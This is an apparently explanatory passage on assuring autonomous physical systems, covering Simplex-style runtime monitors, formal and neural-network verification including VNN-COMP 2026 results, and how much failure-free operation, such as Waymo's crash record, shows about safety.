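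Farrell and colleagues propose four ways of combining the two:

| Combination | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inside the loop | The agent does the analysing and planning | A pipeline-inspection robot reconfigures itself when one of its skills performs badly |
| Loop above the agent | The loop changes the agent's goals or plans | An underwater vehicle gets a shorter mission when its battery runs low |
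| Agent above several loops | The agent chooses the mission mode, and a separate loop keeps each mode stable | A drone changes from searching to returning home |
| Agent as a safety shell | The agent intercepts unsafe actions by a separate controller | A robot inspects a nuclear facility |

These combinations are closer to design sketches than tested solutions. Farrell and colleagues say that integrating the two architectures verifiably is still an open problem. Placing a loop above an agent is especially awkward because the loop may give the agent a new plan during a mission, and checks of the old plans do not cover the new one. A safety shell built as an agent can explain its interventions, but it is a larger program to verify than a stopping-distance formula.

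### A separate safety system for a nuclear robot

Nuclear facilities need regular pictures of areas that contain radioactive material, and a robot can take them without exposing people to radiation. Farrell and colleagues describe a design based on a small mobile robot, the AgileX Scout Mini. The control system carries out the inspection while a safety system runs in parallel. The two must be physically separate and independent, with enough redundancy and segregation to make them reliable.

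This is stricter than adding a monitor to the control software. If both programs ran on the same computer, one crash could disable both. If they shared a camera, a smudge on the lens could mislead both. To be fully independent, the safety system would need its own sensors, computer, power and means of stopping the wheels.

Separation adds expense and weight and shortens battery life, drawbacks that matter more on a small drone than in a nuclear plant. The safety system in this design is itself "intelligent", so it still needs its own verification. Farrell and colleagues say that engineers have yet to demonstrate acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings.

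### When the monitor relies on faulty perception

A car's monitor may calculate stopping distances perfectly and still fail if it gets its list of obstacles from the same neural network that the planner uses. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor treats the road as clear and allows the car to continue. The input manager in F3269 helps when the data are obviously wrong, such as a distance that jumps by 50 metres between readings, but it cannot add a pedestrian the network missed.

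A better remedy is to give the monitor a separate, simpler source of information. A laser scanner can detect that something solid is in the car's path without classifying it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a proposal for runtime assurance, cites an extension of Simplex in this direction called Perception Simplex, which aims to provide verifiable collision avoidance in cars whose obstacle detection is faulty.

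This remedy works for solid obstacles, but a system can recognise many road hazards only by interpreting the scene. The freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered in 2026 may have been clear for some distance beyond the cones. If so, a scanner that looks for solid objects would not have detected a hazard there. To enforce a lane closure, a monitor has to recognise it, which brings back the original perception problem.

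### Needless interventions and lost usefulness

Larger margins make a monitor safer but also more annoying. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering, even though it is a collision-avoidance system. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

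In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out which activations pilots would regard as needless. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment for recovery. An activation within that time counts as justified because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The right balance between false alarms and missed hazards depends on the machine. Lift doors can reopen needlessly many times a day, because otherwise they might close on someone. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, but suppressing false alarms can be worse. Uber's one-second delay, meant to suppress them, used up most of the time in which the car could have slowed for Elaine Herzberg.

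Some systems make interventions gentler by replacing the switch with a filter that selects the safe command closest to the one the complex controller issued. A drone flying diagonally towards a wall would lose only its motion towards the wall and could continue alongside it. Hobbs and colleagues say that these filters avoid chattering but generally need more computing power.

Limits that are too tight may keep the system safe but stop it from doing its job. A rule that kept the drone 5.1 metres from every wall would prevent it from taking close-up pictures. A rule based on the stopping-distance formula, with the same 1-metre margin, would let the drone approach to 2 metres as long as it flew no faster than 2.1 m/s. A more accurate sensor would allow a smaller margin and let the drone go closer still.

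Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how often the backup takes over, how much it changes the commands, and how wide a range of conditions the complex controller can still operate in. Developers should report these figures along with the share of missions completed, because otherwise a drone that never takes off would get a perfect safety score.

### When stopping is not safe

The backup needs a state in which the machine can remain safely, or at least long enough for help to arrive. A drone can hover safely only until its battery runs out. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so engineers can use a circular holding path that is clear of obstacles. Spacecraft can move into a safe orbit.

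A driverless car on a motorway has no equally simple option. Its backup may have to keep driving, change lanes and find a hard shoulder, so it must perceive other vehicles and predict their movements. The backup then starts to resemble the complex controller it was supposed to restrain. This may be the most serious limit on applying Simplex to road vehicles, because the design depends on a backup simple enough to trust.

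One response is to replace advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can work. In one of its case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. This approach allows more capable backups, but the checks need correct information about the surroundings. Aircraft that know each other's positions can meet this condition much more easily than a car in traffic.

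The alternative is to apply the coverage rule strictly by keeping the car off roads where its backup has no safe place to stop it. That would exclude some motorways without hard shoulders, which a robotaxi company may be reluctant to accept.

### Controllers with fewer signals to check

In a modular car, the perception software passes a list of objects to the planner, and a monitor can check that list for sudden changes. Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg several times, and a monitor could have treated those changes as a reason to slow down. An end-to-end controller turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Unless its developers add other outputs, a monitor can use only the images, the commands and the car's movement.

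Recent research treats internal signals as something designers must deliberately provide. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a Simplex loop because fully verifying realistic learned systems is still infeasible. The loop's monitor relies on a symbolic model of the world, and on interfaces between neural networks and explicit symbols, to expose the system's internal workings. If an end-to-end controller lacked such interfaces, much of the monitor would have nothing to check.

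Developers could train the network to output a list of objects as well as a steering command, but the steering may not depend on the list. The network might identify a cyclist correctly and still steer as if the road were empty, so checking the list alone would not show that the steering is safe.

Runtime assurance can work without internal signals. F3269 allows a monitor that tracks only the whole aircraft's behaviour, and the drone's stopping-distance rule works the same way whether its controller is modular or end-to-end. But for a rule such as giving way to a cyclist, the monitor needs the cyclist's position and direction of travel. Engineers would need to build a second perception system to supply these, which would reintroduce much of the modular software that the end-to-end design was meant to replace.

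Sifakis (2026) sees growing interest in returning from end-to-end to modular designs. He argues that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee the failure rates of around one in 100 million hours that some safety-critical systems require. Modular designs give monitors more to check, but a monitor that looks for sudden changes still misses an error that recurs in every image.

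## What can mathematical proof establish about an autonomous system?

Runtime assurance works only if the monitor, the switch and the backup controller all work, so engineers need strong evidence that they do. A team could fly a drone at a wall 1,000 times and still miss the one speed at which a rounding error makes the monitor switch too late. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property, and it can cover every speed at once.

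A proof about an autonomous system holds only under its assumptions. For example, a proof that a drone will avoid collisions may assume that its distance sensor is wrong by at most 1 metre. If the sensor cannot detect a glass wall, that assumption fails and the drone can still hit the wall, even though the proof is mathematically valid. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes a backup controller that keeps a laboratory spacecraft within a line-of-sight limit. The controller's guarantee depends on the assumed equations of motion, a bound on outside disturbances, the limits of the actuators and a verified set of backup states.

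### Four methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A simplified model of the system and its surroundings, and a property | "True", or a sequence of steps that breaks the property | Once its sensors confirm that a person is ready, the robot eventually releases the object |
| Theorem proving | A program or algorithm with stated assumptions and guarantees | A proof, or a list of steps the tool could not prove | The chosen grasp has the lowest score of all candidates |
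| Neural-network verification | A trained network, a range of inputs and the permitted outputs | A proof, a counterexample or no answer in time | Small changes to this image never change its label |
| Runtime verification | The record of one run, and a property | A verdict on that run | The camera never delivers an empty image |

Nine components with ten states each can combine in a billion ways, so engineers have to leave much of the detail out of a model before a model checker can explore it. Model checking suits software that makes decisions by explicit rules. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit on record from one that deliberately speeds to avoid an accident. A model checker could prove that the car never chooses to exceed the limit it has on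 record, which would rule out deliberate speeding but not speeding caused by a wrong record.

Theorem proving can cover inputs of any size. Suppose a program goes through a list of possible grasps and stores the one with the lowest score. The engineer supplies an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every step. Here, the invariant is that no grasp checked so far scores lower than the stored one. Each step preserves this, and by the end of the list the program has checked every grasp, so the stored grasp must have the lowest score. If the theorem prover finds no proof, the program may be wrong, or the engineer may need a better invariant.

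Runtime verification takes much less computation, because the monitor examines only what happens during a run. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker. One violation is enough to establish that the system broke the requirement in that run, but a run without violations doesn't guarantee that the next will have none.

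### Carrying bounds through a neural network

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so engineers can prove things about its output even though nobody can explain its weights. The usual property is local robustness. Take an image x and let ε be the largest change allowed in any pixel. The network is robust at x if

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every pixel i: label(x′) = label(x).

Even a small image has far too many such variants to test one by one. A verifier can instead replace each pixel with a range of values and calculate the range of every neuron. Consider a toy network with two inputs and two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

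h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.45.

The network reports a pedestrian if s is above zero. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 0.35, so it reports one. If each input value can change by up to ε = 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Then h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so s is at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.15. The network therefore reports a pedestrian for every input in these ranges.

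| ε | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Range of s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.55 | Proved |
| 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.05 to 0.75 | Undecided |
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.6 | −0.45 to 0.95 | Undecided, but a counterexample exists |

At ε = 0.1, the network is robust even though the lower bound on s is negative. The bound combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and x₁ cannot have both values. If the verifier splits the range of x₁ at 0.6 and bounds s separately on each half, s is at least 0.05 in both, which completes the proof. At ε = 0.2, splitting cannot prove robustness because the input (0.6, 0.2) gives s = −0.05, and the network misses the pedestrian.

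The leading tools combine tighter bounds with this kind of splitting. The number of cases can double with each split, so the tools sometimes run out of time.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Verification tools compete every year at VNN-COMP to prove or refute properties of neural networks within a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

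The networks range from about 100 parameters in synthetic tests to 138 million in an image classifier. The table shows the winner's results on five of the 24 sets of problems.

| Task | Parameters per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules for the turn advice over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 186 |
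| Image classification with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness with ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Robustness with ε from 1 to 15 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Image classification with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Some of the aircraft network problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Refuting a property is also useful because it gives developers a specific input on which the network breaks the rule. A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winning tool handled the largest network easily, but no tool proved any traffic-sign property.

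Verifiers are themselves software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Rounding is another source of error, because many verification algorithms assume that computers do exact arithmetic.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer, the tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. The additional proofs may be correct, but the organisers cannot confirm them. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that other software can check.

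### Why a robust network can still misperceive

A network is robust near a given image if it gives the same label to every image close to it. Robustness does not make the label correct, since a network that labels every image "road" is perfectly robust. Verifiers therefore start from test images whose correct labels are known. Engineers want proof that the network recognises a pedestrian in every image that contains one, but verifiers cannot prove this without a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

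The changes the proofs cover are also very small. With ε = 1/255, each pixel may change by one brightness step out of 255. One set of problems covers camera movements instead, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A pedestrian who opens an umbrella changes many pixels by far more than one step, and a camera at a new junction produces images that are not within ε of any test image.

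Developers can train networks to withstand larger changes, but the networks become less accurate. On a standard set of small colour images, Ladner and colleagues list a network trained for ε = 2/255 that classifies 84% of the images correctly and is provably robust on 66%. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classifies 57% correctly and is provably robust on 35%.

Another approach is to describe the relevant images with a second network that generates them. In one set of problems, a generator draws the view of a car ahead from the distance to that car and four numbers that control the surroundings. The tools must prove that a perception network estimates the distance correctly for a whole range of these inputs. The winning tool proved 8 of 21 of these properties and refuted 12. A range of distances means more to an engineer than a range of pixel values, but the proof covers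 only images that the generator can draw, so it does not apply in fog if the generator never draws fog.

### Grasping a spent rocket motor

Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) combined proofs and monitors on one robot in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*. A spacecraft with a depth camera, an arm and a two-fingered gripper must grab a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pull it closer. The software turns the camera image into a cloud of points, removes the background and stray points, divides the nozzle into smooth patches and chooses where to grip. Verification began when development was almost complete, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a retrospective on several projects.

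The team first modelled the system's architecture and split one piece of software into an image filter and a grasp finder so that they could state requirements for each. They then wrote 20 requirements in the restricted English of NASA's FRET. The two top-level requirements are that the spacecraft must grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and that it must not collide with the target. The other 18 add detail, such as the force of the grip.

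The team verified the filter and the grasp finder with Dafny, a tool that checks programs against stated assumptions and guarantees. They translated the algorithm from Python by hand and wrote simplified versions of library functions that Dafny lacks. Dafny then proved every required step automatically. The proofs establish, for example, that the filter never returns an empty cloud and that the selection step picks the grasp with the best angle among those that pass a first check.

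These proofs are about the Dafny translation, not the Python program that controls the robot. They also use exact real numbers, whereas the robot's computer rounds. The formal requirements probably guarantee less than a reader of the English text would expect. The English text specifies "several candidate grasping points", but the formal version requires only that their number be at least zero, which is always true. If the filter's first step would remove every point, the Dafny version returns the unfiltered cloud. This satisfies the requirement that the cloud not be empty, but it leaves the background in the image. If no grasp meets the criteria, the grasp finder returns the first candidate.

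The team used runtime monitors for eight requirements, most of them about the camera, the arm and the gripper. The tool ROSMonitoring intercepts messages between the robot's software components and checks them against a formula from FRET. For example, when the gripper closes, the next message must show that the gripper is near the chosen point. The team ran the monitors on logs after each experiment.

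They did this in a simulator and on a laboratory testbed with two robot arms, one of which moved the target as if it were weightless. In one run they injected a fault by cutting the gripping force to 40 newtons. The nozzle slipped out of the gripper during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported a violation about 134 seconds after the robot first detected the grasp. A single fault that the engineers chose themselves is weak evidence that the monitors would catch others. The monitors also could not have prevented the slip, because they read logs.

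The monitors revealed more when no faults were injected. The requirements specified a grip of exactly 180 newtons and a pull of 0.3 to 0.5 metres, and the simulated robot met both. The real gripper could not always reach 180 newtons, its maximum, and the real arm's safety mode cut the pull short. Farrell and colleagues changed the requirements to a grip of 100 to 180 newtons and a pull of at least 0.2. They give the distances in metres in their list of requirements but in centimetres when they discuss this change. The formal requirement contains only numbers without units, so no tool could have detected the inconsistency.

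Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. The engineers placed the camera at the required distance themselves and judged by eye whether the arm followed its path. The third requirement, that the target be motionless before contact, held because nobody moved the target. A spent rocket motor in orbit may well be tumbling, so this is probably the most important gap between the study and a real mission. Capture also involves pushes and recoil, and *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* points out that a guarantee for satellite capture would need models of contact and momentum and a validated way to recover.

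### Different proofs joined by contracts

The proof about the image filter assumes that the camera delivers at least one point. Engineers cannot prove this about a camera, but a monitor can check it for every image. The filter then guarantees a non-empty point cloud, which is what the grasp finder assumes. Such contracts let engineers use a different method for each component and still draw a conclusion about the whole chain. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies this idea to robots built from separate modules.

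According to the workshop report, engineers also verified the neural networks that interpret sonar images for the underwater vehicle that follows pipes, as well as parts of its complete control loop. They used simulation to validate their models, and further calculations to allow for uncertainty about the surroundings.

A complete chain of contracts can still guarantee too little. The requirement of "at least one point" is enough for the proofs about the filter and the grasp finder, but a picture of a solar panel also satisfies it. To exclude the solar panel, the contract would have to require that the points belong to a nozzle, and the engineers would face the perception problem again.

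### Checking one requirement in three ways

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies several methods to the same requirement and compares the results. The robot, BERT 2, helps a person assemble a table and has to hold out a table leg for the person to take. The person should look at the leg, take hold of it and pull gently. If the sensors for gaze, hand position and pressure all confirm this within a time limit, the robot lets go. Otherwise it must keep its grip.

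The researchers used three methods:

- Model checking of a model with about 300 lines and nine modules, four of which represent the person. It covers every possible sequence of steps but contains little physical detail.
- Simulation with the robot's real code and a simulated person. It includes physical movement but covers only the cases that testers run.
- Experiments with the real robot. These are the most realistic, but time, cost and the safety of volunteers limit their number.

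The researchers began with the share of successful handovers, because comparing two percentages can reveal a modelling error that comparing two yes-or-no answers would miss. They set targets of 95% for a factory and 60% for research. Their first model assumed that the person is always attentive and that each of three sensors is right 95% of the time. They estimated the sensor accuracy because they had no measurements.

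If the three sensors are each right in 95% of readings and err independently, all three are right in about 86% of readings (0.95³), which is below the factory target. If the robot may try a second time and the new errors are independent of the first, success rises to about 98%. But if a sensor that fails once keeps failing, for instance because the person's cap confuses the gaze tracking, a second attempt does not help. A model checker can calculate the result under either assumption, but only measurements can show which assumption is right.

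When the methods disagree, Webster and colleagues look for the cause in the models, the translation of the requirement, or the tools. They correct the fault and repeat the comparison. In the handover study, the methods disagreed at first but agreed after repeated corrections.

Adjusting a model until it matches an experiment is a good way to find mistakes, but the match is then no longer independent evidence that the model is right. A stronger test would be to leave the model unchanged and use it to predict the results of new experiments, for example with people who have never worked with the robot.

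### Adding up mixed evidence

Before engineers can combine results, they have to know that the methods checked the same property, and the handover study shows how easily properties can drift apart. One of its written requirements is that the robot shall hand over the object if the human is ready. With simplified names, the formula for the model checker is

G (sensors_confirm → F object_released),

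where F, without a time limit, means "eventually". As in the FRET formula for braking, the condition is only what the sensors report. If the gaze sensor misses a person who is ready, the robot keeps the table leg and the formula is still true, but an observer in the laboratory would count a failure. A proof and an experiment could therefore reach different verdicts on "requirement 3" without either being wrong.

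Published standards seldom answer such questions. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. Engineers have to translate the standards themselves. Webster and colleagues drew on three ISO standards for robots to write their requirements, which they concede are ambiguous. One requirement forbids the robot from closing its hand when the human is "too close", without giving a distance.

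Even if all the methods check the same property, engineers have no agreed way to calculate how much confidence the combined results justify. Suppose a proof and a set of simulations each have a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. The chance that both miss it is 1% if they fail independently, but as high as 10% if they share a wrong assumption, such as that a person is paying attention. The true figure depends on how much the methods have in common, which nobody knows how to measure. Engineers can at least list the assumptions the methods share and design experiments to test those first.

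Chance and colleagues doubt that even consistent results from several methods are enough for systems that work in widely varying surroundings. They recommend continuing to check such systems during operation.

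## How much failure-free operation would show that a system is safe?

Operating a system in the real world tests all of it at once, including assumptions that engineers forgot to write down. It also yields a single number, the rate of failures per hour or per mile. But if failures must be very rare, even a long record without any is weak evidence that they are rare enough.

### The zero-failure rule

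Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

P(no failure) = e^(−λt).

An unsafe system can therefore have a clean record by luck. If r is the highest acceptable rate, a system that fails at rate r gets through t hours with probability e^(−rt), and a worse system does so less often. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, testers have to run the system long enough to make this probability 1 − C or less:

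e^(−rt) ≤ 1 − C, so t ≥ −ln(1 − C)/r.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Showing that a system meets Sifakis's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is also the limit for SIL 4, therefore takes about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand machines running day and night would take 34 years.

"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would fail during at least 95% of tests this long, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe. Even systems well within the limit often do not pass. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

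### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to safety*. In the United States, 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test cars drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

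More frequent events need far less driving:

| Event | US rate in 2013, per 100 million miles | Event-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The mileage requirement for deaths depends on which year's death rate is used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the requirement to 224 million miles.

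Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show, before cars go on sale, that they are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. In a mailing-list debate in December 2025, Derek Jones called one of their calculations silly because it assumed only 100 cars, when a carmaker could have 100,000 on the road. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that this changes the question, because a regulator has to decide whether to allow a large fleet before its record can show that it was safe. Aviation authorities have the same problem. Most types of large airliner have had low accident rates, but an authority has to judge whether a new type will be an exception.

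### What one failure or an update does to the result

The rule assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test miles resemble the miles the system will drive later, and that the system does not change. It also assumes that what happens in one mile does not affect the next.

Unrepresentative test miles can make a dangerous car look safe. Suppose a car has 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in dry weather and 10 in rain. Testing it only on dry roads would give a rate of 0.5, but if a tenth of its future miles are wet, its overall rate will be 1.45, which is worse than the rate for human drivers in 2013.

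Runs may not be independent when a fleet passes the same badly marked junction every day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the chance of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed. Assessors then have to state how confident they are in each kind of dependence.

If a failure occurs during the test, the claim can still be supported, but the test has to run longer. The figures below use the 2013 death rate for human driving and count each fatal crash as one failure.

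| Failures seen | Number that replaces 3 in the rule | Miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. Suppose a company plans for no failures, sees one, and keeps driving to 435 million miles in the hope of seeing no more. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver can then pass in two ways, so its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

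A software update weakens the argument more than a single failure does, because in principle it resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same software version. A fleet that covers 5 million miles a week would have to leave its software unchanged for 55 weeks to collect enough miles. A developer who finds a dangerous fault in week 10 should fix it, and the count would then start again.

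### Starting from what engineers already know

The zero-failure rule uses only a car's mileage, while Bayesian methods also use earlier evidence. Assessors first state how probable they think different failure rates are (the prior), then adjust these probabilities according to how well each rate explains the test results.

But few engineers can justify a probability for every possible rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask for much less, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

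In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate, and assessors want 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as people. The least favourable prior places the remaining 10% just above the human rate, since a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a good one. Now suppose the fleet drives 69 million miles without a death. A car that meets the goal would manage this 99% of the time, and the bad car 47% of the time. The new confidence is

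(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95.

So 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of what the zero-failure rule requires. Other starting points give very different answers:

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows the main objection to the method, that the conclusion can depend entirely on the prior. Strigini, who helped to develop the method, accepts that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence people can have beforehand. He and Bev Littlewood made a similar point about airliners in 1993. The limited flying before certification adds almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence that an aircraft will have at most one accident in a billion hours. An aircraft with 100 times that accident rate would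 still have a 99.95% chance of completing 5,000 test hours without an accident.

The method is still useful despite this objection, because assessors can see what they have to defend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% confidence could come from the record of similar systems and from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. It would be hard to justify 90% confidence that a driverless car on a motorway is 100 times safer than human drivers, because the car's backup may itself need to recognise traffic.

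A single fatal crash raises the mileage required by Zhao and colleagues' formula from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. This is because the least favourable prior after a crash is one in which a car that meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

An update no longer resets the count to zero, but doubt about the new version can add millions of miles. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and if 80% confident, about 170 million more. Zhao and colleagues apply the same figures to a car that moves to a new city.

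### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's cars have now driven nearly the mileage that Kalra and Paddock thought a test fleet could not reach. According to Waymo's data page, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The page compares them with human drivers only on surface streets in five areas, so it provides no evidence about safety on the freeways that the company withdrew from in November.

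| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The reduction in injury crashes was 96% at intersections and 93% for crashes involving pedestrians, but only 48% for rear-end crashes.

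The method follows Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers that covered 56.7 million miles. It has four main steps:

1. Take Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA.
2. Take human crashes from police records and human mileage from state data, for passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same counties.
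3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
4. Raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The human and robotaxi crash rates both count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Using the first measure for human drivers and the second for robotaxis would make the robotaxis look about twice as dangerous as they are.

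### Disputes about the human benchmark

The correction for unreported crashes raises the human rate by almost half. Without it, however, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) avoided the correction in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They read reports of 736 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police to each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The judgements are subjective, and the check is only partly independent because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions.

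The city results show a larger problem. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that this gap may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. The two human benchmarks also differ for San Francisco. The table gives injury crashes per million miles, with the human rates from Teoh and colleagues raised by the same correction that Waymo uses.

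| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's benchmark | Benchmark from Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 |

The benchmarks are nearly the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. The likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive and where people crash more often. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but its result of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends on that weighting. With the other benchmark the reduction is still large, at 64% in San Francisco and about 68% across the four cities together.

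Empty cars are another complication, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 66% of human drivers' crashes led to an injury, compared with 28% of driverless cars' crashes. The share rose to 44% when the driverless car had someone inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain the fall in pedestrian injuries, or the fall in airbag deployments, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

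Jang's comparison doesn't need mileage, so it can include companies that publish none. It can show how driverless cars crash, but not whether they crash more or less often than people. In the more serious rear-end collisions, a driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into the back of human drivers' cars. This is evidence against the possible criticism that robotaxis cause others to hit them by braking abruptly, but with only 13 such crashes, the difference could be chance.

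People also disagree about which human drivers automated cars should be compared with. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. A comparison with professional drivers would also be useful, but public data are scarce. One early attempt, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often in San Francisco as Uber drivers did.

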